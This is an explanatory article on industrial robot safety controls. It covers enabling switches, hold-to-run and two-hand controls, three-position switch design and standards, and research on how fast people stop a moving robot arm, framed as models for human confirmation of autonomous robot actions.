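# Enabling Switches, Hold-to-Run and Two-Hand Controls as Models for Human Confirmation of Robot Actions

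## What are enabling devices, hold-to-run controls and two-hand controls?

Enabling devices, hold-to-run controls and two-hand controls are safety controls for machinery, usually worked by hand. With all three, the dangerous part of the machine can move only while a person keeps pressing the control, and it stops when they let go. Factories use them on robots, presses and cutting machines, mainly when people work close to a machine with its power on.

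Teaching a robot is this kind of work. A technician enters the fenced area around a robot arm carrying a teach pendant, a handheld unit for moving and programming the robot at close range. The technician drives the arm to each point of a path in turn, storing each position, until the robot can repeat the path alone. To see whether a welding torch meets its seam, the technician may have to stand within the arm's reach while the motors have power.

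The fence cannot protect the technician, who is inside it. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate and keeps it stopped until the gate closes. While the gate is open, the robot cannot move, so the technician cannot teach it. If a colleague closes the gate behind the technician, the interlock no longer prevents the robot from running with a person inside.

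The technician also can't rely on knowing what the arm will do next. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes how a worker can tell an overhead robot to go left and see it go right, because the robot's left is not the worker's. One program can call another that runs at a different speed, and some programmed movements are rare enough to surprise people who know the machine. OSHA also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, setup and repair rather than normal operation. In one case, an arm moved unexpectedly during a programming sequence and struck a worker. OSHA lists three possible causes and does not choose among them: the worker did not know the program, stood where the view was poor, or had no pendant with an enabling device.

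### The three controls

A draft revision of ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for designing safe machinery, defines all three controls (ISO, 2025).

An enabling device is an additional control, used alongside a start control, that lets the machine function only while a person keeps actuating it. It does not start the machine itself. On a robot, it is often a switch in the body of the pendant. The technician holds the switch with one hand and gives the motion command with the other, by key or joystick, and the arm moves only if both inputs are present. DGUV Test's *Principles of testing and certification for electromechanical enabling switches and enabling devices* (2016), which a German certification body uses to examine these switches, requires the manufacturer to warn in the instruction manual that the enabling switch must never be the sole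 trigger of a hazardous movement. Most enabling switches on robots also cut out when squeezed hard, which gives them a third position. Engineers often use an older name for the held switch. *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (2022), for example, lists the "dead-man button" among the necessary features of a robot console.

A hold-to-run control both permits and commands motion. The machine starts moving when someone presses the control, keeps moving while they hold it, and stops when they let go. Leaning on it by accident therefore starts the machine, whereas leaning on an enabling switch does nothing until a command arrives from elsewhere.

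An enabling switch and a hold-to-run button can be on the same pendant. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020), to move an ABB robot at full speed in manual mode, an operator has to hold the enabling switch in its middle position and also press a separate hold-to-run button. If a hazard arises, ABB instructs the operator to release or squeeze the enabling switch.

A two-hand control is a pair of buttons that the operator must press together, one with each hand, and keep pressed for the hazardous motion to continue. Like a hold-to-run button, it commands motion, but it also keeps both of the operator's hands on the buttons and out of the machine while the machine moves. ISO 13851 (ISO, 2019) sets out the requirements for these controls. The buttons protect the operator because they are placed far enough from the danger zone that a hand cannot reach it before the motion has stopped.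 Releasing either button ends the output signal. In all but the simplest type, the operator must then release both buttons before the machine will start again, so the operator cannot restart it by wedging one button down and pressing only the other.

A two-hand control protects only the person pressing the buttons, not a colleague who reaches into the press from the side. An enabling device has a similar but less strict limit. ABB makes the person holding the switch responsible for observing the safeguarded area, so a second person inside the fence depends on the holder to notice danger and use the switch to stop the robot.

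These names describe functions, and one device can fit more than one of them. ISO notes in its standard on two-hand controls that some arrangements of enabling or hold-to-run devices, and some crane controls that need both hands, may also meet the definition of a two-hand control.

| Control | What the person does | What ends the motion | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling device | Holds a switch and commands the motion separately | Letting go of the switch (or squeezing it hard, on a three-position type), or ending the command | The holder; others only if the holder sees them in danger |
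| Hold-to-run control | Presses one control and keeps it pressed | Letting go | The operator; others only if the operator sees them in danger |
| Two-hand control | Presses two buttons, one with each hand, and keeps both pressed | Letting go of either button | Only the person pressing |

### How an emergency stop differs

An emergency stop works the opposite way from these controls, because the machine keeps running until somebody acts. ISO defines it as a function that is triggered by a single human action and intended to avert or reduce a hazard. Somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act, find the button and press it, which a person who has fainted or whose arm is trapped may be unable to do.

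With a held control, the machine can run only while someone keeps holding the control. Someone who drops the pendant or walks away therefore stops the robot without deciding to. This design assumes that a person in trouble will let go (or, on a three-position device, clench), and will do so soon enough to help. But if the person stops paying attention to the control, the machine tends to stop, whereas with an emergency stop it keeps running until someone presses the button.

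An emergency stop command persists until somebody resets it, and under the ISO draft they must do so at the place where the command began. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a further command. A held control, by contrast, is for routine use, and a technician may grip and release it many times while teaching one path.

For these reasons, engineers keep held controls and emergency stops separate. DGUV Test forbids red for the actuator of an enabling switch because a person might mistake it for the emergency stop. If an enabling switch latches after a hard squeeze, the manufacturer must state that it is not a substitute for an emergency stop. According to *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots*, the emergency stop typically has its own communication line, separate from the one for movement commands, and works purely in hardware. A held control can also fail, for instance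 by not sending a stop command when the person lets go. If the failure of a hold-to-run control would create a risk, the ISO draft also calls for a separate stop control.

### Operating modes and the rule for open guards

A mode selector sets a robot to operate either with a person holding a pendant or in an empty cell. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview of the current robot safety standard by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a selector that a person can lock in each position, for example with a key, and that allows only one mode per position. The standard has requirements for an automatic mode and two manual modes, one at reduced speed and one at high speed.

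In manual mode a trained person directs the robot, often from close by. OSHA puts the limit for reduced speed at 250 millimetres per second, to give the person time to step aside. At that speed an arm takes four seconds to cover a metre. If the enabling device also connects to other equipment in the cell, that equipment stops with the robot when the person lets go. The device gives permission to move, and ABB says anyone who enters the safeguarded space should bring it along to enforce a single point of control.

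In automatic mode, the robot runs its program without anyone holding a control, and the fence, interlocks and sensors protect people. The exception is what OSHA calls hand-guided control. A worker steers a powered arm by hand, for instance to lift a heavy box onto a truck, and the arm moves only while the worker presses a hold-to-run device, even though the system is in automatic mode. Other robots share a space with people under limits on force, or on speed and distance, and need no held switch.

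When the person releases any of these controls, the machine must enter what engineers call a safe state, in which it should harm nobody. For an arm bolted to the floor, the safe state is standstill. The motors can stay powered during standstill if the safety system checks that nothing moves, which OSHA describes as a monitored standstill. Standstill is a less obvious choice for a machine that has to balance. ISO is drafting a separate standard for legged and other self-balancing industrial robots, which could become unstable without power.

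ISO 12100 sets a general rule for teaching, setting, fault-finding or cleaning when the machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled. The machine's hazardous parts may move only while a person continuously actuates an enabling device, a hold-to-run control or a two-hand control. The 2003 version allowed only these three, while the 2025 draft gives them as examples.

The held control is only one of four conditions that must apply at the same time. The special mode must also switch off every other mode and reduce the risk, for instance through lower speed or force or through movement in small steps. Finally, it must prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous movement by touching the machine's sensors, on purpose or by accident. An accident in OSHA's manual shows the need for this last condition. A service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot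 was in automatic mode. Once clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, which no one had intended, and the robot continued along its path and struck the worker. Because the rule never allows the switch to be the only protection, it is hard to tell how much of the technician's safety comes from the switch and how much from the low speed.

The wording of ISO 12100 is still changing. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a regularly updated article by the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, reports that the 2025 draft failed its vote and that a third draft went out for comment in summer 2026. For now, the 2010 edition remains in use.

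### One-time approval and sustained permission

Suppose the robot plans its own movements, and its designer wants a person to agree before it does certain things. The designer adds a confirmation gate, a point at which the robot may not continue until a person gives a physical input. There are two quite different ways to build one.

One-time approval authorises an action with a single input, whereas sustained permission lasts only as long as the person keeps giving the input. Suppose a robot waits for permission before carrying a heavy crate across a workshop, a trip of thirty seconds, and a visitor steps into its way after ten seconds. Under one-time approval, the button press still authorises the trip, so the person who gave it has to stop the robot some other way, most likely with an emergency stop. Under sustained permission, the person can stop the robot by releasing the button.

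A two-hand trip can look the same as a two-hand control, but it requires one-time approval rather than sustained permission. Pressing its two buttons starts a machine cycle that runs to its end even if the operator lets go. The ISO draft also describes a "limited movement control device", which falls between the two. Each press produces a small, fixed amount of travel, as with an inching or jog button. The operator still approves the motion in advance, but the motion is small, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

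Sustained permission is not simply stronger than one-time approval. A held switch shows that a hand is there at each moment, but not whether the holder is looking, which is presumably why ABB has to put the duty to observe into a written caution. It also doesn't show what the holder expects to happen. A one-time approval can at least follow a description of the plan, so the person has something definite to agree to.

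Some autonomous machines already use held switches. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a small research vehicle for self-driving experiments that can move only while an operator holds a "dead man handle". Releasing the handle disables propulsion at once. A relay in the safety chain lets the vehicle drive only when its controller commands it and the safety conditions ahead of the relay are met. A second relay can physically disconnect the traction circuit, whatever the software is doing. Like an enabling device, this design requires a separate input to permit motion as well as a command to move.

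A technician using a pendant supplies both the command and the permission, requesting a movement with one hand and permitting it with the other. The technician therefore has some idea of what is coming and can compare it with what the arm does. When a robot plans its own actions, the person supplies only the permission and may learn what the command was by watching the robot carry it out. The question is how much we can learn about human confirmation of an autonomous robot's actions from industrial devices designed for a person who knows the intended motion.

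## Why does an enabling switch have three positions?

A two-position enabling switch stops the robot only when the person lets go. A startled person may squeeze harder instead, which keeps the switch on and the robot moving. A three-position switch also turns off when the person squeezes past the middle position, so either reaction stops the robot.

In Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design*, Jeff Fryman, director of standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, a US trade body, warns that the two-position type "can truly be a dead man switch", a play on its old name. He adds that people may be especially likely to hang on to something that is supposed to protect them, such as an enabling switch.

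*What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a guide from IDEC, a Japanese company that makes these switches, argues that the switch has to treat both letting go and squeezing as a stop because nobody can predict which a startled person will do. This reasoning holds even if people squeeze only rarely.

### The off-on-off sequence

Epson's *Enable Switch*, part of the manual for a robot pendant, calls the three positions home, enabling and panic. In the home position, nobody is pressing the switch and its electrical contact is open. Squeezing the switch to the central, enabling position closes the contact and gives permission. Squeezing harder, to the panic position, opens the contact again.

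When a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes through the middle position on its way to the released position. If it turned on there, the robot would regain permission to move just as the person was recovering from the fright. *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, by Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues, describes this case, in which a person squeezes the switch, the robot stops, and the person then takes a breath and loosens their grip. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore requires the switch to stay off when it returns from the hard squeeze to the middle.

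This means that the position of the button does not settle whether the switch is on. In the middle, it is on if the hand has just pressed it from the released position, and off if the hand is easing back from a hard squeeze. The switch is a small state machine with four states:

| State | Permission | What the hand does next | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Off | Presses halfway | Enabled |
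| Enabled | On | Lets go | Released |
| Enabled | On | Squeezes past the middle | Squeezed |
| Squeezed | Off | Eases back | Returning |
| Returning | Off | Lets go completely | Released |

The only way into the enabled state is from the released state.

Suppose a technician is teaching a robot to weld. Their left hand holds the switch in the middle position while their right thumb presses a key that moves the arm. They have picked the wrong direction, and the arm comes toward them. Both hands clench. The right thumb presses the key harder, so the command to move continues, but the left hand squeezes the switch past the middle position, which opens the contact and stops the arm. How far the arm travels before it stops depends partly on how fast the technician reacts.

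A few seconds later, the technician sees that the arm has stopped and relaxes their left hand. The switch passes back through the middle position but stays off, even though the right thumb is still on the key. To continue, the technician has to let go of the switch completely and press it halfway again.

Clenching a two-position switch would not have stopped the arm. With a three-position switch that lacked the no-restart rule, the arm could have stopped and then moved toward the technician again, because the motion key was still down.

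### How hard the switch is to hold and to squeeze

A person has to be able to feel the middle position while thinking about something else. According to Fryman, the best designs use two springs. The person first presses against a light spring, which pushes the switch back to off when they let go. In the middle position, the switch stops against a much stronger spring, which only a hard squeeze compresses.

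An early Japanese prototype measured the squeeze with light. Fukaya, Ikeda and colleagues built it at the Research Institute of Industrial Safety, a laboratory of Japan's labour ministry, and describe it in *Improvement of Operation Devices Suitable for Aged Workers* (1993). Pressing the button against a spring moves a part with a slit in it. In the right range of travel, light shines through the slit onto a sensor, and a circuit turns the switch on only if the sensor's signal lies between two limits. They designed the switch to check intention, so a press counts as deliberate only if it is neither too weak nor too strong.

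The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set limits on these forces in 2006 in IEC 60947-5-8, its standard for three-position enabling switches. Fukui and colleagues report that holding the switch in the middle must take no more than 10 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a one-kilogram weight. Pushing it past the middle must take at least twice the holding force. The IEC published a newer edition in 2020. IDEC's guide refers to that edition for examples of where to use the switches but gives no force limits from it, so a designer should check the 2006 figures against the 2020 edition.

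IDEC's own switches had a much wider gap between the two forces. In 2000, Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues gave figures for two designs in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*. Both took about 3 newtons to hold. The company's 1997 switch took about 15 newtons to push past the middle, and its new one took about 25. A 3-newton switch that only just met the later standard would cut out at 6 newtons, so a technician who pressed 3 newtons too hard would stop the robot. The margin was about 12 newtons on the 1997 switch and about 22 on the newer one.

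The holding force is low to prevent fatigue. Miyauchi and colleagues write that teaching a robot can take a whole day, and the technician has to hold the switch for much of it. The same hand may also carry the pendant. Parsons and Mavor (1988), in *Human-Machine Interfaces in Industrial Robotics*, cite a 1984 study in which many pendants weighed 8 to 15 pounds (roughly 4 to 7 kilograms), but add that most were much lighter.

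The wide gap prevents accidental stops. A technician concentrating on the tip of a welding torch may loosen or tighten their grip without noticing. If the gap is narrow, they have to keep their grip steady or the robot will keep stopping. Both IDEC designs also allow about a millimetre of slack before a loosening hand turns the switch off. The newer one clicks as it turns on, so the technician can feel that they have pressed it properly.

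An enabling switch that accidentally stopped the robot every few minutes would give a technician a motive to defeat it. When Fukaya and colleagues interviewed people at Japanese workplaces and surveyed machine designers, they found that workers widely delayed or skipped stopping a machine because restarting it was so much trouble. Fryman similarly says that operators try to defeat emergency stops that get in the way of the job.

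But a wider gap also makes the panic stop harder to reach. The force limits Fukui and colleagues quote set a minimum for pushing past the middle, relative to the holding force, but no maximum. Most healthy adults can grip with far more than 25 newtons, so four fingers around a handle should manage it. It is less clear that a single thumb could, or a hand holding the pendant awkwardly. Neither IDEC paper reports how hard startled people squeeze, which a designer would need to know to choose between 15 and 25 newtons.

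Miyauchi and colleagues prefer a switch that the whole hand squeezes to one that the thumb presses. They expect the hand to tire less, and a startled person who clenches their hand squeezes the switch directly. Other designs let the technician change hands.

### Several switches and several people

In 2006, ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, required a three-position switch on pendants and other teaching controls, and attached conditions that Fukui and colleagues list.

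The enabling device may be part of the pendant or a separate unit, but it must work independently of every other motion control. Otherwise one fault could both send a false command to move and permit the movement. Letting go or squeezing past the middle position must stop the robot and any other hazard it controls, such as a welding torch.

Dropping the enabling device must not damage it in a way that allows motion. Parsons and Mavor considered a fall of one or two metres onto a concrete floor likely. The switch should be off once the hand lets go, but the impact might jam it or damage a contact. Likewise, if the device sends a signal to other equipment, that signal must indicate a stop when the safety system loses power.

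Some pendants have one switch for each hand, so a tired technician can change hands without stopping work. The robot may move while either hand holds its switch in the middle position. But if the technician squeezes either switch fully, the robot must stop, whatever the other hand is doing.

This override takes some extra wiring. The main contact is open both when nobody is touching the switch and when somebody is squeezing it hard, so the control system cannot distinguish the two from that contact alone. Fukui and colleagues describe switches with an additional monitoring contact that shows which of the two off positions the switch is in.

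If several people are inside the fence, each needs an enabling device, and the robot may move only while all of them hold theirs in the middle position, so any one of them can stop it. A helper can carry a grip switch, which is a handle with an enabling switch but no motion keys. The American robot standard of 1999, ANSI/RIA R15.06, similarly requires anyone who joins the technician in the robot's restricted space to carry and use an enabling device, while the technician keeps sole control of the robot's motion.

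If the helper also holds an enabling switch, the helper no longer depends on the technician to notice danger, but the robot stops accidentally more often because it halts whenever any holder relaxes or squeezes too hard. If three people each slip once an hour, the robot stops about three times an hour.

The helper permits motion without choosing it, like someone confirming the actions of a robot that plans for itself. Under the rule for several people, such permission counts only if a trained person who chooses the motion is also holding a switch.

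Some manufacturers do not support large groups. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device*, a manual page for its robot arms, allows a pendant with a built-in switch, one external switch, or both. The company's safety system does not support several external switches, so at most two people can each have their own switch. Epson is stricter and allows only the person using the enabling switch into the dangerous area.

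### Two contacts that have to agree

When a technician works with the gate open, the enabling switch provides the protection that the gate's interlock otherwise would. IDEC concludes that the switch must be as dependable as the interlock. For an industrial robot, IDEC says this normally means Performance Level d with Category 3 under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems. In a Category 3 system, a single fault must not disable the safety function.

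One such fault is a welded contact. Electric current can fuse the two metal surfaces together, so the switch continues to signal permission after the person lets go. Fukaya and colleagues point out that a three-position switch has the advantage that pressing it further can break the weld. In IDEC's 1997 switch, a hard squeeze forces the contacts open mechanically. When the person lets go instead, only the switch's springs act to separate the contacts.

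Designers put two contacts in the switch, each with its own circuit, and the robot may move only if both are closed. If one contact welds shut, the other still opens when the person lets go, and the robot stops.

The doubled contacts also need monitoring, because after one welded, the robot would keep working normally and nobody would know that it now depended on the other. If the second contact later welded too, releasing the switch would no longer stop the robot. A safety controller detects the first weld by comparing the two circuits. The next time the technician releases the switch, one circuit opens and the other stays closed, which the controller treats as a fault. *Operation of enabling switches*, an instruction sheet for one of IDEC's switches, pairs this "disparity detection" with Category 3 or higher for work near a hazard.

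Two contacts in a healthy switch rarely open or close at exactly the same time, so the comparison needs some tolerance. Universal Robots lets the two inputs differ for one second. This tolerance applies to detecting faults and need not delay the stop. In a circuit that requires both contacts, the robot loses permission to move as soon as either one opens.

### From dead-man switch to international requirement

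Three-position switches became compulsory long after robots reached factories. Parsons and Mavor surveyed ten robot manufacturers for the US Army in 1985 and 1986, eight American, one Swedish and one Japanese. Most of the pendants had an emergency stop button, but only some had a dead-man switch. Some of these required the person to hold and press the pendant itself, and others to rest a palm on it while using a joystick. Taking the hand away cut power to the robot's joint motors. One manufacturer's pendant had no separate switch, but the robot moved only while someone pressed a motion control, which made the pendant a hold-to-run device.

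The Japanese prototype with the light sensor followed in 1993. IDEC developed its first three-position enabling switch in 1997 and describes it as the first developed and sold in Japan. Two years later, ANSI/RIA R15.06-1999 required the three-position type on robot pendants in the United States, but only for new robots. According to Miyauchi and colleagues, the rule became compulsory in June 2001.

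ISO adopted the American requirement in the 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1, which it last revised in 2025. The IEC published a standard for the switch itself in October 2006. Until then, according to Fukui and colleagues, no standard had specified the operating forces, and engineers worked them out by trial and error for each new pendant. IDEC pushed for the IEC standard through a Japanese industry association, with government support, and experts from other countries agreed unanimously that it was needed.

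IDEC therefore helped set the requirements for a product it sells, and its staff wrote much of the published case for that product. This is a reason to look for the original evidence, though it does not make the case wrong.

### Do startled people really clench?

The American standard explains its requirement in a note, which says tests indicate that people in an emergency either let go of an object or grip it harder. The note, as Fukui and colleagues reproduce it, does not identify the tests. Fryman refers to "studies and anecdotal information" but names none of the studies. Miyauchi and colleagues cite the American note and work at the Research Institute of Industrial Safety, but the references they give at that point are two of IDEC's own earlier papers.

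The work at the institute is probably the experiment that Fukaya and colleagues published in 1993. It was done there, deals with this question and predates IDEC's switch. Both papers thank a researcher at the institute called Sugimoto. The tests behind the American note have not been identified, and may or may not be this experiment.

Fukaya and colleagues tested 25 people, 16 of them aged 60 or over, with a real industrial robot. Each person stood near the robot and held a control panel in both hands. The arm worked on the left or right side of a table while the person held down the green button on that side of the panel. A red emergency stop button was in the middle. The participants practised until they expected the arm to follow the same routine every time. The experimenters then asked them to continue, and to press the red button in the unlikely event that the robot ran out of control.

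A few seconds later, each person experienced one of three arm movements. In the mildest, the arm swept past half a metre in front of the body. In the next, it rushed straight toward the person and stopped about 20 centimetres away. Its speed was 1,000 millimetres per second (printed as metres in the report, surely a misprint), four times the reduced-speed limit for manual mode. In the most alarming version, the arm also struck a piece of polystyrene foam on the table and sent it flying at the person.

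When people felt little danger, they kept pressing the green button. When they felt more, they let go, and when they felt more still, they pressed the emergency stop. When they felt the most danger, they pressed the green button harder. The researchers had not anticipated this last response, which they attributed to an inborn reflex that bends the thumb. They noted that it was the wrong thing to do, because the green button moved the robot, and proposed the three-position switch as the remedy.

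The observation is more credible because the researchers were not looking for a hard press. But they do not report how many people responded in each way. The reflex may have appeared in ten participants or in one, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often people clench. The sample was also small, with 25 people across three versions, or only about eight per version on average.

The set-up also differs from a modern pendant in that participants pressed a button with the thumb, whereas many enabling switches sit under the fingers. A thumb reflex may not carry over to a whole-hand grip. The experimenters had told participants to use the emergency stop, and they may have had to let go of the green button to reach the red one, so some releases may have been part of a deliberate action rather than a reflex. *Summary and Subject of Future Studies* (1993), the closing chapter of the same research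 report, adds that the older volunteers had backgrounds ranging from shop-floor to office work, and questions whether researchers should treat them as one group.

That chapter also reports that older people could operate the new devices, including the three-position switch, with no sign of age-related decline. This shows they could use the switch in ordinary conditions, but Fukaya and colleagues do not describe repeating the surprise test with it. Their experiment therefore gives a reason for the third position but does not measure how well it works.

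This evidence may be enough to justify adding a third position, because the extra position costs little and someone who clenches a two-position switch in front of a moving robot could die. A designer would need to know how often people clench, and how hard, to make other decisions, such as how much force the panic stop should take or how much to rely on the switch compared with low speed.

Shigeo Umezaki, who co-authored the 1993 experiment, later led a government-funded project that returned to the question. Its first-year report, *製造現場におけるIoTを活用した安全管理システムに関する研究* (a study of safety management with networked devices in manufacturing), by Umezaki, Shimizu and colleagues (2020), includes an experimental evaluation of the three-position switch. The report concludes that the evaluation had too few participants and that more data were needed. The project's publication list, *研究成果の刊行に関する一覧表*, records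 two 2019 conference posters on the switch's effectiveness.

The same project suggests why better data would be useful. Umezaki and colleagues compared two samples of fatal machine accidents in Japanese manufacturing. Of the 129 deaths between 1989 and 2002, 57 involved working close to moving parts without stopping the machine. Between 2014 and 2018, 85 of 109 did. The samples cover different regions and all kinds of machines, and the researchers think the share rose partly because employers had dealt with the easier hazards first. Still, enabling switches are meant for this type of work.

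In the 1993 experiment, people kept pressing when they felt little danger, a result often left out of the case for three positions. Epson warns in its manual that the enabling switch protects the operator only if the operator notices the danger and reacts correctly. If a robot begins a harmful movement that looks harmless, the person may keep holding the switch in the middle position, and a three-position switch then gives no more protection than a two-position one.

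## Can a person let go in time?

An enabling switch can't stop a robot until the person holding it notices that something is wrong, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime. Whether the person is injured depends on how far the arm travels before it stops and how close it was to them to begin with.

*Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) divides this delay into five parts. The person has to perceive the movement, decide to stop it and move a hand. Then the robot's controller has to process the signal, and the brakes have to stop the arm. Etherton worked at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which was responsible for several of the American experiments on the subject.

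Until the brakes take hold, the arm moves at its full speed. If it then slows evenly, it averages half that speed while braking. The distance it covers is therefore:

*travel = speed × (reaction time + controller delay + half the braking time)*

Suppose a technician takes 0.6 seconds to react, the controller adds 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes evenly over 0.2 seconds. At 0.25 metres per second, the limit for reduced speed in manual mode, the arm travels about 0.2 metres before stopping. At 1.5 metres per second it travels about 1.2 metres. If the technician stands half a metre away, the slow arm stops about 0.3 metres short, but the fast one reaches them after a third of a second, before they have let go.

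The example favours the fast arm by assuming that it also stops in 0.2 seconds, which takes brakes six times as strong. If the brakes could slow both arms only at the same rate, the fast one would travel nearly two metres. But in the original example, three-quarters of the travel at either speed happens while the person is reacting, so most of the research has been about reaction time.

### A model of the reaction

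*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides the reaction into perception, decision and hand movement, and proposes a way to estimate the time each takes. An arm at distance *d*, approaching at speed *v*, arrives after *d/v* seconds. The person avoids it only if the three times add up to less than *d/v*. The model covers only the person, so a designer has to add the response times of the controller and the brakes.

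Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. In the model, this time falls exponentially as the movement becomes easier to notice, from perhaps 300 milliseconds for a barely noticeable movement towards a floor of about 50 for an obvious one. How noticeable a movement is depends on the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background and what else the person is doing. Helander and colleagues expected the last of these to be the hardest to measure. If the movement is too hard to notice, for instance because the technician's back is turned, the model gives no perception time because the person can't be expected to notice it.

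For the hand movement, they used Fitts' law, a well-established formula for how long a person takes to reach a target:

*movement time = M × log₂(D/S + 0.5)*

*D* is the distance from the hand to the stop button, *S* is the size of the button and *M* is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a 2.5-centimetre button 20 centimetres away, the formula gives a movement time between 0.22 and 0.37 seconds. A held switch removes most of this time because the hand is already on the switch and only has to open or clench. The formula covers only movement to a target, so it gives no estimate for a release.

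The decision to let go is more like a judgment that can be wrong than a delay. A robot's dangerous and safe movements look much alike, so the person has to tell them apart on uncertain evidence. Helander and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how different dangerous movements look from safe ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of danger the person wants before stopping the robot. Someone with a strict criterion rarely stops the robot needlessly but misses more real dangers.

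The theory also gives the best criterion for a given situation:

*criterion = ((1 − p)/p) × g*

Here *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, and *g* is the person's gain from letting a safe movement run instead of stopping it, divided by their gain from stopping a dangerous one instead of letting it run. With a criterion of 20, the person stops a movement only when the evidence is at least 20 times more likely to come from a dangerous movement than from a safe one.

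Suppose, for illustration, that one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and that missing it is 50 times as bad as a needless stop. The formula then gives a criterion of about 20. If dangerous movements are fairly distinct from safe ones (a sensitivity of 3, in the theory's units), the person stops 69% of the dangerous movements and fewer than 1% of the safe ones. With a criterion of 1, they would stop 93% of the dangerous movements but also about 7% of the safe ones, which would make teaching a robot almost impossible. A person who responds sensibly to rare danger will therefore still miss some of it, even if they react quickly.

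Real people tend to choose less extreme criteria than the formula recommends, which here would mean stopping the robot more readily. But Helander and colleagues point out that pressure to "keep the line moving" makes people less willing to stop it, as does anything that makes restarting burdensome. Managers can change the criterion through instructions and feedback, whereas sensitivity depends on things like lighting and skill. An enabling switch probably also makes the technician more willing to let go on a suspicion, because they can press it again at once after a needless stop, while an emergency stop needs a reset.

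The model was meant as a framework for experiments, and most of its constants still had to be measured. A conference paper from the same year, *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987), questioned whether reaction time was the main problem, because a technician absorbed in a task may not detect an unexpected movement at all. The paper cites a study of 170 cases in which three problems accounted for 145: a sudden start that nobody had programmed, a robot or neighbouring machine that nobody had stopped, and uncontrolled movement.

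### How fast alert people stop a robot

Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. Each watched a robot arm move back and forth along a line and hit a button if it went past its usual end point. A run had 20 to 30 movements, and the arm overshot on three randomly chosen ones.

At 15 centimetres per second, the arm travelled 6 centimetres too far on average before the men hit the button, and at 45 it travelled 10.9 centimetres too far. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because the men reacted sooner to a fast overshoot. Their reaction time fell from about 400 milliseconds at 15 centimetres per second to 310 at 25 and about 250 at 45. The distances are roughly speed multiplied by reaction time, so they include little or no braking distance.

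These times are close to the best that can be expected, because the men had no other task, knew what an overshoot looked like and saw one in every seven to ten movements. A technician may go for months without seeing the robot do anything dangerous.

*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes a similar test in which nine men aged 20 to 30 pressed a button when a General Electric robot passed its expected stopping point. The researchers recorded the overrun distance and how often a man failed to respond to a movement he should have detected. An average reaction time leaves out such failures, which can be common. In a Japanese experiment, people who could hear a small robot but not see it missed 30% of its starts from half a metre away and 50% from a metre and a half, in a room about as noisy as an office.

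That result comes from Fukaya (1993), *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, a chapter in the same research report as the surprise experiment in which some people clenched. In the main part of the study, nine people aged 64 to 75 and four in their early twenties pressed a stop button when a medium-sized industrial robot started unexpectedly. When they only watched the robot, the older group took 0.26 seconds on average and the younger group took 0.24. When they also read numbers aloud from a screen, the averages rose to 0.38 and 0.31 seconds.

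Participants reacted faster in other trials, where they rested a hand on the arm instead of watching it. Fukaya suggests that a moving arm pushes the hand and interrupts whatever the person is doing, whereas a small movement at the edge of vision is easy to miss. Even with a hand on the arm, the older group's reaction time rose to 0.44 seconds when they had to add one to each digit of the numbers they read. Age mattered mainly when participants had something else to do, and some older participants were much slower than others.

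In *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989), five students and four industrial workers monitored a robot while doing another task. Beauchamp measured the overrun, which is how far the arm moved before they detected an unexpected motion and responded. The overrun was longer when the arm moved faster, when the other task was more demanding, and when the motion began at the edge of the person's vision.

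Dim lighting, at 10 lux, lengthened the overrun, but raising the light above 100 lux did not shorten it further. Poor light and low contrast between the robot arm and its background may each have lengthened the overrun more when the robot was fast. This is roughly what the model of Helander and colleagues would predict, since all of these conditions make a movement harder to notice. With nine participants, the size of each effect is uncertain, and the size of the combined effects is even less certain.

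A technician can easily meet several of these conditions at once, for example when watching a weld seam with busy hands while the robot arm's elbow is off to the side. The reaction times of alert people in the pilot experiment are then a poor basis for deciding how close the technician may stand.

### Letting go compared with pressing a button

Most of these experiments timed people pressing a stop button. Someone already holding an enabling switch should be faster because they do not have to reach for anything, but the research only partly shows how much faster.

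In Fukaya's preliminary trials with the small robot, participants took an average of 0.39 seconds to respond when their hand was already touching the stop button and 0.72 seconds when it was away from the button. When they were reading and had to wait two or three minutes for the robot to start, the times were 0.61 and 0.92 seconds. Having the hand in place saved about 0.3 seconds in both cases. In that time, a robot travels about 8 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second and nearly half a metre at 1.5 metres per second. The evidence is indirect, because participants pressed a button rather than releasing or squeezing a switch they were holding.

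An American experiment did require people to let go of a control. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, studied where to put the emergency stop button on a pendant. Twelve men held down a touch pad with three fingers while they watched a robot. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the stop button. Each man made 60 stops, three with each of two button sizes in each of ten positions.

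Average reach times ranged from 0.110 to 0.169 seconds across the button arrangements. Buttons on the front of the pendant, beside the other keys, were the quickest to hit, and a one-inch button was over 7% quicker than a half-inch one. A robot moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel about 1.5 centimetres further with the slowest arrangement than with the fastest.

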